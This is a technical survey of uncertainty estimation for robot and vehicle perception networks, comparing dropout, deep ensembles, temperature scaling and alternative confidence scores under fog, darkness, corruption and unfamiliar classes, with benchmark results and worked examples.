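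Nearly every pass therefore gives a gap between 4.7 and 5.3 and a confidence of at least 0.99. With half the units off, most passes still give a confidence above 0.98. The passes agree because the evidence is spread over many units, and they would agree just as much if the folds belonged to a nurse's gown. If the whole gap came from one unit, about one pass in ten would give each class a probability of 0.5, and the variation would be obvious.

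### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks of the same design, each trained on the whole training set but with different random initial weights and with the examples in a different order. The ensemble's class probabilities are the average over its M members:

p̄ = (1/M) Σ_m p_m

For a distance, each member predicts a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m², as in Kendall and Gal's depth network. The ensemble's mean μ is the average of the members' means, and its variance is

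σ² = (1/M) Σ_m σ_m² + (1/M) Σ_m (μ_m − μ)²

The first term is the average of the members' predicted variances. The second measures how much their distance estimates differ.

Suppose the nurse is 1.5 metres away and every member predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If the members place her at 1.5, 4.0, 3.8, 1.6 and 4.1 metres, the ensemble's standard deviation is 1.2 metres, which should trigger an alarm. If they place her at 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0 metres, the ensemble's standard deviation is only 0.12 metres, although the average estimate is wrong by 2.5 metres.

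Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that random starting weights and random ordering of the training examples made the ensemble members differ enough for good results. Results got worse when they also gave each member its own random resample of the training set, which might be expected to add variety but contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples.

An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training, memory and computation of one. The members can run in parallel, as dropout passes can. Engineers can also train a single smaller network to imitate the ensemble's output.

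### Labels, boxes and pixels

The three methods are simplest to apply to a single class label. The table shows how they are extended to a detector's boxes and a segmenter's pixels.

| Method | Class label | Bounding box | Pixel | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One T for all class probabilities | New class score, same position | The same T at every pixel | One division per logit |
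| Monte Carlo dropout | Average and variation over N passes | Average score and variation in position over matched boxes | Average and variation at each pixel | N passes |
| Deep ensemble | Average and variation over M networks | Average score and variation in position over matched boxes | Average and variation at each pixel | M passes and M sets of weights |

Each pass or member returns its own list of boxes, so software first has to decide which boxes refer to the same object, usually by how much they overlap. It can then average their class probabilities and apply the variance formula to each edge of the box. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested that formula on tables of numerical data, not on detectors. If no pass or member returns a box for the nurse, the software has nothing to match and produces no score.

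Temperature scaling does not affect the position of a box. A similar correction multiplies all predicted standard deviations by one constant, s. With the penalty that Kendall and Gal used, the best s² is the average of r²/v on held-out data, where r is the error and v is the predicted variance. If errors are typically twice the predicted standard deviation, s is 2. If the model places a nurse at 4 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the correction raises the standard deviation to 0.2 metres, which is still far too small for an error of 2.5 metres.

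A segmenter's temperature T is chosen to minimize the average loss over all pixels. Road, sky and buildings fill most of a street scene, so they largely determine T, and a small obstacle of a few hundred pixels hardly affects it.

### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

When a method produces several sets of class probabilities, researchers often split the total uncertainty into a part that each prediction has by itself and a part that comes from disagreement. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

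H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for two classes is 0.693 nats. For M predictions with average p̄,

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + disagreement

The left side is the total entropy, and the first term on the right is the average entropy of the members. The disagreement, called mutual information, is zero only when all members give identical probabilities. Many researchers interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

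Suppose five members judge whether a patch of the image ahead is road or an obstacle, and their probabilities for "road" are 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98. The average is 0.98, so the total entropy is

−0.98 log 0.98 − 0.02 log 0.02 ≈ 0.098 nats

The members' own entropies are 0.098, 0.135, 0.056, 0.098 and 0.098, which average 0.097. That leaves a disagreement of about 0.001 nats.

Now suppose the probabilities are 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.85. The average is 0.60 and the total entropy is 0.67 nats, close to the maximum. The members' own entropies average 0.35, so the disagreement is 0.32 nats. (Five members that all said 0.60 would have the same total entropy but no disagreement.)

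If the patch is really an obstacle, the ensemble's average favours the wrong class in both cases. When the votes are split, the total entropy and the disagreement are both high, so a monitor using either would raise an alarm. When all five votes are near 0.98, both measures are close to zero, and comparing the members cannot reveal the mistake because they have all made it.

### Why members make the same mistakes

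If five ensemble members were each wrong on 5 per cent of images and their mistakes were independent, all five would be wrong on about one image in 3.2 million. But if half of each member's mistakes came from a cue that misleads all five, they would all be wrong on at least one image in 40.

Distance estimates have the same problem. Let each member's error have a standard deviation of 1 metre, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two members. The typical error of the average of M members is

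√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M) metres

while the typical spread between the members is √(1 − ρ) metres. With five members and no correlation, the average is typically wrong by 0.45 metres and the spread is 1 metre, so the spread is a cautious guide. With a correlation of 0.9, the average is typically wrong by 0.96 metres and the spread is only 0.32. Adding members barely helps, since even 100 of them would leave a typical error of 0.95 metres.

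The members of a standard ensemble are likely to make correlated errors because they differ only in their initial weights and the order of their training examples. They share the images, labels, list of classes and network design. All five can therefore learn the same shortcut, such as recognizing a car by the shadow under it, or make the same mistake because of a gap in the labels. Random starts lead to different answers where the training data leave the answer open, but the members tend to learn the same wrong answer where the data consistently support it.

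Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found an example of this when they trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then showed it letters. The ensemble was more uncertain about the letters than Monte Carlo dropout, which remained highly confident about some of them. But the ensemble's members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1, and disagreed more about letters that looked less like the training digits.

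### How much disagreement adds

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether disagreement among ensemble members is a separate warning sign of unfamiliar images. They built ensembles from ten network designs trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. As expected, the members disagreed more on images of the same classes that came from other collections or had added blur and noise than on the usual test images.

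However, the individual members were also less certain on those images. When Abe and colleagues compared usual and changed images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same for both. The differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. Disagreement therefore added little information beyond the members' own uncertainty. Abe and colleagues advise caution about using ensembles to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

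They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network of about equal performance, to find out whether the two improved on the same images. For each image, they measured how much each reduced the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth) relative to one small network. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the usual test images and 0.76 on a newly collected set, about what they would expect from two ensembles of equal performance. This suggests that disagreement within an ensemble mostly identifies images that a better network would handle better, so it would miss mistakes that better networks also make.

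These changed images all belonged to known classes. Xia and Bouganis (2022) studied images of unknown classes in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine other image sets, ranging from closely related classes to medical images and random noise. The table gives averages over the nine sets.

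| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.860 | 62.1% |
| Total entropy of the ensemble | 0.882 | 58.0% |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.881 | 57.5% |
| Disagreement | 0.835 | 78.8% |

Disagreement alone did worse than a single network's entropy, with an FPR95 of 90 per cent compared with 59 per cent on photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection. Xia and Bouganis explain that members can disagree strongly only when they are individually confident, and on most unfamiliar images they were not. They attribute the ensemble's advantage to averaging the members' entropies, which cancels some mistakes because the members misclassify different images as familiar or unfamiliar.

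The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of images selected because a trained network had classified them confidently, although they belonged to none of its classes. Disagreement was the best-performing score on this set. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members were individually more confident on these images and so could disagree more. This is the most encouraging result for robots, since ImageNet-O is closer to confidently wrong perception than the other eight sets. It suggests that some confident errors are peculiar to one network, and that networks trained from different starting points can expose them. Performance was still poor overall, with an FPR95 of 77 per cent for the ensemble's total entropy.

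Training the members of an ensemble to disagree more, so that they share fewer mistakes, can make the ensemble worse. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets, using four penalties to encourage or discourage disagreement. Encouraging disagreement improved 73 per cent of the ensembles of small networks but worsened 61 per cent of the ensembles of large networks. On ImageNet, the strongest encouragement reduced accuracy from 71.5 to 70.2 per cent.

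They explain that large networks get most images right with high confidence, so most of the extra disagreement falls on predictions that were already correct. Training cannot direct it only at the mistakes without knowing in advance where they will be. Encouraging disagreement did sometimes help large networks that predict continuous quantities, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. This makes the approach more promising for distances than for class labels.

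Using networks of different designs also helps, but only slightly. Abe and colleagues (2023) formed more than 1,400 such mixed ensembles and found that the best ones usually combined the most accurate networks, which disagreed very little. If this pattern holds for perception systems, disagreement will become a rarer signal as the networks improve.

### Fewer errors to detect

The strongest argument for ensembles is that they make fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer to detect. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reduced the error rate from 22.2 per cent with one network to 19.1 per cent with five. In Xia and Bouganis's experiment, it fell from 19.0 to 16.3 per cent. Both ensembles removed about one error in seven.

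The ensemble's cross-entropy loss on any image is never higher than the average loss of its members, because the logarithm is a concave function. The improvement over that average is larger when the members differ more, and it is zero when all five give the same wrong answer with the same confidence.

In their 2022 paper, Abe and colleagues accept that ensembling reliably improves both accuracy and uncertainty estimates over those of a single member, and they note that training one large network to match an ensemble is not always easy. They dispute the belief that an ensemble provides a kind of protection that a better single network would not. For a robot with a fixed computing budget, the choice between five networks and one larger network may depend mainly on which is easier to train and run.

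## What happens to these estimates when conditions differ from the training data?

When conditions change, a network's confidence usually falls, but by less than its accuracy does, and on some inputs it does not fall at all. A monitor that flags confidence below a threshold may still catch an error when the score drops a little, but it cannot catch one when the score stays high.

Both outcomes can occur in the two-class network from the temperature scaling example. It gave every image a logit gap of 5, was right 90 per cent of the time, and needed a temperature of about 2.3 to lower its confidence to 0.90. If fog cut its accuracy to 60 per cent and its logit gap to 4, its confidence at the same temperature would be 0.85, which is 25 percentage points too high. A temperature of about 10 would correct this, but engineers cannot find that value without labelled foggy images. A monitor with a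 threshold of 0.87 would still flag every foggy image. If the gap stayed at 5 instead, the confidence would stay at 0.90, and the errors would be silent failures because no threshold could separate the foggy images from the clear ones.

Two models can have the same expected calibration error (ECE) even if a confidence threshold catches far more errors from one than from the other. If a model is 60 per cent accurate in fog and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.80, its ECE is 0.20. A second model also has an ECE of 0.20 if it gives half its predictions a confidence of 0.60 and the other half 1.00, and is right 60 per cent of the time in each half. Flagging predictions with confidence below 0.85 catches all of the first model's errors but only half of the second's.

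### Corrupted photographs: the 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) published the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under changed conditions, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers on ordinary images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on altered copies of the test images. They used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at five strengths, for a total of 80 altered test sets per dataset.

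They compared plain softmax confidence with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of ten networks. They also tried stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a range of values for each weight instead of a single one, and versions of dropout and SVI that need less computation because they apply only to the last layer. The dropout and SVI methods used 128 predictions per image, far more than most robots could run.

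Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the corruption grew. Each group in the table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error (ECE) across the corrupted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (lower quartile / median / upper quartile) | ImageNet (lower quartile / median / upper quartile) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 |
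| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 |

Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated confidence on unaltered images but lost that calibration as corruption increased. On CIFAR-10, its ECE was lower than the ensemble's at the lower quartile but much higher at the upper quartile, where strongly corrupted sets probably dominate. It still improved on plain softmax throughout the table. When Ovadia and colleagues scrambled some of the inputs in a dataset of ad clicks, however, temperature scaling made the probabilities slightly worse.

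Ensembles held up best on the photographs. Enlarging them to as many as 50 members helped, but about five members gave most of the gain. To check whether the advantage came simply from having more units, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single networks, but accuracy and calibration did not improve under medium or strong corruption. This result is consistent with the comparison by Abe and colleagues, because they chose a larger single network that performed about as well as their ensemble, and doubling the filters did not produce such a network.

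The ensemble could have a low ECE and still be of little use. On a quarter of the corrupted ImageNet sets, its Brier score was 0.835 or worse, while assigning equal probability to all 1,000 classes would score 0.999. For a perfectly calibrated model, a Brier score of 0.835 implies an average confidence of no more than about 0.41. A monitor would correctly flag most such images, but the robot would have little usable perception left.

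The last-layer methods, which need less computation, were slightly worse calibrated than plain softmax on CIFAR-10, with a median ECE of 0.136 for dropout and 0.135 for SVI. Full SVI performed best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits but was hard to train on larger problems, so a ranking of methods on simple images may not hold for images from a robot's camera.

### Inputs from unknown classes

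Ovadia and colleagues also tested inputs that belonged to none of the training classes. When they tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, temperature scaling produced the most uncertain predictions, and those from ensembles were also fairly uncertain. When they tested networks trained on handwritten digits on images that were not digits, most methods produced confident predictions.

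Their test on DNA sequences measured confident errors more directly. The classifiers were trained to recognise 10 classes of bacteria, then tested on a mix of sequences from those classes and from 60 unknown ones. Ensembles performed best, but even the best method was right less than 65 per cent of the time when its confidence was at least 0.9. A monitor that accepted predictions at that threshold would therefore have been wrong about more than a third of them. That share depends on how many unknown sequences the test contained, and a robot might meet unknown objects far less often.

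### Are newer classifiers better?

The networks in the 2019 benchmark were ordinary ResNets. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) found that some later designs did better. It tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet and on altered or newly collected versions of it. Two of the best-calibrated families, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, don't use convolutions, the small sliding filters that ResNets depend on. Their calibration still got worse as image corruption increased, but more slowly than in the other families.

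Within most model families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images, as Guo and colleagues had found, but better calibrated on strongly corrupted ones. Minderer and colleagues suggest that network design is a major cause of the differences between families. Pretraining one ResNet-based model on 300 million images instead of 1.3 million left its expected calibration error (ECE) after temperature scaling at 0.0185.

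They also asked whether a user should prefer an accurate classifier or a well-calibrated one when the classifier can decline to answer. The more accurate of the two they compared had a classification error 0.08 lower, while the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. With a fixed penalty for declining and a larger one for a mistake, the more accurate classifier had a lower total penalty as long as it declined no more than 70 per cent of inputs. For a robot with similar penalties, a more accurate network would be a better choice than a slightly better-calibrated one.

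Small differences in ECE call for some caution. Minderer and colleagues show that, within one model family, more accurate models can appear better or worse calibrated depending on how many bins are used to calculate ECE. But their main comparisons between families held under several ways of measuring calibration.

Later work has confirmed part of the improvement and found limits to the rest. Hekler and colleagues found that their recent classifiers started out underconfident, which gave them a margin against overconfidence on corrupted images too, so their ECE fell as corruption increased. Temperature scaling removes that margin. It cut the ECE of ConvNeXt from 0.094 to 0.016 on ordinary ImageNet images, but raised it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because they fooled an older network. For another recent model, EVA, scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two strongest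 levels of corruption.

Correcting underconfidence generally requires a temperature below 1. Forbidding such values would keep the margin, but the network would stay underconfident in ordinary conditions and the monitor would raise more needless alarms.

The improvement disappeared when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the test images in 15 ways. The ECE rose along with the error rate in every design they tested, including ConvNeXt. They conclude that good calibration on corrupted ImageNet images comes from training, especially pretraining on large amounts of similar data, and not from the design. The pretraining comparison by Minderer and colleagues does not test this conclusion, because it measured calibration on ordinary images. If a robotics team fine-tunes a large network on a few thousand pictures of its own building, the network's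 calibration may also worsen as its error rate rises.

### Street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness

Segmentation networks for driving showed less improvement than classifiers. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) tested networks trained on Cityscapes, whose images show European cities by day in mostly good weather. They tested them on two harder datasets, one from Hyderabad and Bangalore and the other, ACDC, containing street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

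Between Cityscapes and ACDC, segmentation error roughly doubled for the newer designs and roughly tripled for older ResNet-based networks, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose about 40-fold for both. That factor is large partly because the starting value was very small. For example, a 40-fold rise from an ECE of 0.005 gives 0.2, which would still be serious for a vehicle that uses confidence to decide whether to brake.

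This contrasts with the results for ImageNet classifiers, and de Jorge and colleagues warn that trends in classification do not always transfer to segmentation. The skin-lesion results suggest that the difference may arise because both sets of networks had been fine-tuned on narrow, uniform collections of images, whereas ImageNet photographs vary widely. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

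A temperature fitted on Cityscapes gave only a small relative improvement on the other two datasets. de Jorge and colleagues also grouped the calibration images by appearance and fitted a separate temperature for each group. This helped on ACDC only if the calibration set included images from the new conditions. Without them, a night scene gets the temperature of the daytime group it most resembles.

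Local temperature scaling worked better. It trains a small second network to predict a temperature for each pixel from the image and the segmenter's logits. Although this second network was trained only on Cityscapes images, it substantially reduced the calibration error on ACDC. For some segmenters, the error was lower than with a single temperature fitted on ACDC itself.

Local temperature scaling also improved the ranking of wrong pixels against right ones on ACDC, which a single temperature can hardly do. This is encouraging for monitors, because the second network may use evidence in the image, such as darkness, that the segmenter's confidence does not reflect. The ranking did not clearly improve on the other datasets.

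De Jorge and colleagues averaged each network's confidence over all pixels and used it to detect whether an image came from unfamiliar conditions. The most robust networks, which segmented best, tended to be the worst at this, and a small 18-layer ResNet was the best. That may be acceptable if a network performs well in rain, since an alarm is then less necessary. It becomes a problem when the network is accurate enough for its average confidence to look normal but has mislabelled a critical patch of road.

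### Detectors can stay calibrated while they miss more

Object detectors can fail in a way that ECE does not measure. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime driving images and tested them on ACDC without further training. They measured accuracy with mAP50, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and draws fewer false boxes. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and its overlap with the true box is more than half the area the two cover together.

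| Detector | mAP50, clear | mAP50, night | ECE, clear | ECE, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0.256 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.316 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.317 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.278 | 0.202 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.280 | 0.104 | 0.438 | 0.579 |

Every detector did worst at night. Fog barely reduced accuracy, while rain and snow reduced it by 16 to 35 per cent. The three YOLO detectors lost more than half their accuracy at night, but their expected calibration error (ECE) fell slightly. Mahin and colleagues interpret this to mean that the agreement between confidence and correctness remains stable in poor visibility.

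That reading is right for the boxes the detectors reported, but the ECE leaves out every object without a box. Suppose ten people are in front of a vehicle. By day, its detector reports ten boxes, each with a confidence of 0.8, and eight are right, so it misses two people. At night, it reports five boxes at the same confidence, and four are right, so it misses six. The ECE is zero both times because 80% of the reported boxes are right, which matches their confidence.

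The results for YOLO11m are similar to this example. About 75 per cent of its "person" boxes were correct in clear conditions and 74 per cent at night, but the share of people it found fell from 55 to 36 per cent. A monitor that checks the confidence of each box would probably have missed this drop.

Faster R-CNN and DETR also became more overconfident or otherwise worse calibrated about the boxes they did report. DETR's results may have little to do with its design, because it performed poorly even in clear weather, and Mahin and colleagues trained every detector with the same learning rate. They trained each detector with only one random seed, so the small fall in the YOLO detectors' ECE could be due to chance.

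*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two earlier experiments that support the same conclusion. Oksuz and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN variant on one driving dataset and tested it on another, and its errors at the chosen threshold were mostly missed objects. Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated a detector for foggy street scenes. Its confidence then better reflected how well its boxes fitted, but fog still made the boxes worse. Both groups set their thresholds on familiar data, so neither could guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions.

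### Five detectors and a stop sign

Comparing several detectors can expose some of these misses if at least one of them detects the object. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested this on stop signs at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their ensemble contained two YOLO detectors and three from the DETR family, all trained on the same large set of everyday photographs.

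The researchers recorded each detector's score for "stop sign", replaced any score below 0.20 with zero, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five scores. The mean had to reach 0.75 before the vehicle came within its stopping distance, and it had to stay there. They calculated that distance in metres as

stopping distance = s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f)

where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 30 miles an hour with a one-second reaction time, this comes to about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). Vassilev and colleagues used a dry-road distance of 25.55 metres for their rainy simulations too, so a result that looks safe in rain could still be unsafe.

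Researchers ran 972 scenarios in a driving simulator, varying cloud, rain, fog, the position of the sun and whether something partly hid the sign. They ran another 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction, including graffiti and altered signs. Many scenarios caused no difficulty. Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun (which also represented night) had the largest effects.

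In several difficult scenarios, disagreement between the detectors gave a useful warning. On a rainy night with an ambulance partly hiding the sign, the mean score climbed to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 metres and then recovered. The scores were widely spread throughout, so a monitor tracking the standard deviation could have raised an alarm. But the mean was still close to zero at the stopping distance, and a warning that starts there may come too late for a comfortable stop.

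The detectors also stopped disagreeing during some of their worst errors. In clear weather with an altered stop sign, their mean confidence that the sign was there fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the vehicle approached. The spread narrowed at the same time, which means the detectors had come to agree that there was probably no stop sign.

Two tests with a real car under human control produced both patterns. In each, a person stood in front of the sign and hid part of it. At 10 miles an hour, the mean dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was about 10 metres away, and the spread widened sharply. The detectors recovered just before the car reached the stopping distance of 6 metres.

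At 25 miles an hour, the mean stayed near zero from 39 metres down to the stopping distance of 19 metres, and the spread was very narrow. The mean did not pass 0.75 until about 13 metres. All five detectors missed the sign while there was still room to stop, so a monitor based on disagreement would not have raised an alert. The detectors had different designs but made the same mistake, perhaps because they were trained on the same photographs or because too little of the sign was visible.

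The 0.20 cut-off may have created some of this agreement. Raw scores of 0.19, 0.02, 0.15, 0.01 and 0.18 all become zero, which hides the weak evidence of a sign that three detectors had found. A lower cut-off would preserve that evidence but also let through more false detections.

The study covers one kind of object, mostly in simulated images that are not photorealistic, and two road tests cannot show how often such failures occur. Vassilev and colleagues treat a low mean with a narrow spread as a critical indicator of systemic failure. They could recognise it as a failure because they knew there was a stop sign ahead. On a road without one, the five detectors would normally all report nothing, which produces the same pattern, so a vehicle with no other information could not use it as an alarm.

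## Do newer confidence scores find failures better than plain softmax confidence?

Comparing several networks doesn't help when they all make the same mistake, so researchers have looked for other signs of error within a single network. Most of these scores are worse than the maximum softmax probability at finding ordinary mistakes. Some are better at finding unfamiliar objects or errors caused by image noise, but none is better across all kinds of failure.

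### Four alternatives

The maximum logit score is the largest logit before softmax. The energy score combines all the logits:

energy score = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Many papers define energy with the opposite sign. Unlike softmax confidence, both scores change when every logit shifts by the same amount. The corridor robot's logits of 6, 1 and 0 have an energy score of 6.01. Subtracting 20 from each logit leaves the softmax confidence unchanged but lowers the energy score to −13.99. If unfamiliar objects produce low logits for every class, a threshold on either score can detect them.

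The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Engineers calculate the average features μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features normally vary. For an image with features f,

distance = min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

A deviation adds more to the distance in a direction where the training features vary little. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the distance when the feature's variance is 4, but 16 when its variance is 0.25.

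ConfidNet is a second network that learns to predict the probability the first network gives to the true class. If the first network gives a nurse a probability of 0.991 for "curtain" and 0.007 for "person", its softmax confidence is 0.991, but ConfidNet's training target is 0.007. ConfidNet needs such mistakes to learn from, but a large classifier makes few on its own training images.

Perturbation consistency measures whether the answer changes when the image changes slightly. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, make six copies of each image, using a two-degree rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their score is

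consistency = ½S + ½(1 − D)

where S is the share of copies that keep the original label and D is the average change in the top confidence. If five of the six copies keep the label and confidence changes by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.89.

### Testing the scores on the same failures

Separate research fields had developed these scores and tested them differently. Studies of misclassification mostly used images similar to the training data. Studies of out-of-distribution detection measured whether a score could separate two image collections, regardless of which images the network got wrong.

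Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from these fields on the same failures. Their six image collections were wildlife photographs, tissue slides, house numbers, ImageNet objects, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Depending on the collection, the test images resembled the training images, showed known classes in a new form (such as an unfamiliar breed), belonged to new classes, or had one of 15 kinds of corruption at one of five strengths.

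The performance measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds. If one of ten predictions is wrong, the AURC is 1 per cent when that prediction has the lowest confidence score, because the monitor accepts it last, and 29 per cent when it has the highest. Unlike the AUROC, the AURC also improves when the network makes fewer mistakes.

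The table gives the AURC (lower is better) of three scores from a Vision Transformer. The new-class rows exclude the network's mistakes on known classes.

| Test images | Softmax | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, known classes in a new form | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
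| Wildlife, familiar | 8.6% | 11.1% | 18.8% |
| Wildlife, known classes in a new form | 7.1% | 8.8% | 17.0% |
| Wildlife, new classes | 26.7% | 27.1% | 36.0% |

No published alternative beat simple softmax confidence across the whole range of failures. Maximum logit and Mahalanobis distance were most useful when new classes came from a very different kind of image. Softmax scores were clearly better on the more varied changes to known classes.

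ConfidNet's results varied widely. With a smaller convolutional network, its AURC on familiar wildlife images was 14.3 per cent, worse than softmax's 6.2 per cent. On familiar tissue slides, its AURC was 0.5 per cent, half of softmax's 1.0 per cent.

Earlier work had reported that ConfidNet beat Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in AUROC, which measures how well a confidence score ranks correct predictions above mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result, but they also found that the network with dropout made fewer mistakes. Because AURC also depends on accuracy, averaged softmax confidence from the dropout passes had the better (lower) AURC, 6.7 per cent against ConfidNet's 7.3 per cent on CIFAR-100.

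Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make softmax confidence look worse than it is. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a logit gap above about 17 gives a probability of exactly 1, so the monitor cannot rank those predictions by confidence. For the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for finding errors was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.693 with 16-bit numbers. A robot that uses 16-bit arithmetic to save time could lose much of its monitor's ability to find errors. Dividing the logits by a temperature before softmax reduces the problem.

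### Why the best score depends on the failure

Ordinary mistakes often occur when an image fits two known classes about equally well. Suppose an image of a half-open door produces logits of 10 for "door", 9.5 for "curtain" and 0 for "person". Its softmax confidence is only 0.62, so a monitor using that score would flag the image. But its energy score is 10.47, compared with 6.01 for the earlier image with a confidence of 0.991. Energy and maximum logit both rank the ambiguous image as safer because it strongly resembles something in the training data.

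Conversely, if the logits for a horse in the corridor are all low but one is well above the rest, the energy score can flag the horse and softmax confidence cannot.

The Mahalanobis score fails under feature collapse, when the network has not learned the features that would distinguish a new object. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The score separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

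Even when useful features exist, engineers may not know which ones they are. Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the most informative directions in the feature space of networks trained on ImageNet, which raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others.

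*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives a general reason for this. The best possible score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the ratio

p_new(x) / p_train(x)

which compares how likely input x is among the new inputs with how likely it is among the training inputs. The top of the fraction depends on what the robot will encounter, so a score that is ideal for horses may be poor for fallen ceiling tiles.

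A monitor can combine two scores and accept a prediction only if it passes both thresholds. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested this on ImageNet images mixed with images from unknown classes, counting every accepted unknown as an error. When the unknown classes were similar to the known ones, the AURC was 24.1 per cent for softmax alone and 35.6 per cent for energy alone. Adding a Mahalanobis threshold to softmax reduced the AURC to 22.6 per cent. When the unknown images were very different from the known classes, the same addition reduced it from 9.8 to 7.7 per cent.

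Those combined figures are optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds at each acceptance rate, chosen with the test labels. In a more realistic trial, Li, Sha and colleagues set the thresholds for softmax and another score using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, then tested them on handwritten digits. Adding the second threshold raised the F1 score, which is high when a monitor accepts most of the correct predictions and little else, from 24.4 to 26.0 out of 100. With thresholds chosen on the test images, the F1 score would have risen from 27.2 to 31.9.

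### Medical images

In medical classifiers, even a change of hospital can alter which confidence score works best. Bungert and colleagues tested scores on chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, microscope images of cells and CT scans of lung nodules. They corrupted the images, used images from other hospitals or laboratory batches, and included disease variants absent from training.

No published alternative beat softmax across these tests. Averaging softmax confidence over dropout passes worked best overall, but the improvement was usually small. On X-rays from a different source, for example, it reduced the AURC from 23.1 to 22.1 per cent. ConfidNet was better than softmax on familiar lung nodules (5.8 against 6.7 per cent) but worse on unfamiliar types of nodule (15.7 against 12.1 per cent). On microscope images from new batches, its AURC was 61.9 per cent, compared with 32.4 per cent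 for softmax.

On the unfamiliar types of skin lesion, every score had an AURC between 45.5 and 51.1 per cent. The classifier chose only between "benign" and "malignant", so its accepted predictions were about as reliable as random guesses.

A confidence score learned during training performed best on skin images from a New York hospital but poorly on those from one in Barcelona. Dropout made the scores worse on darkened X-rays and better on brightened ones. A team that tested only one hospital or one brightness change could easily have chosen the wrong score for the other.

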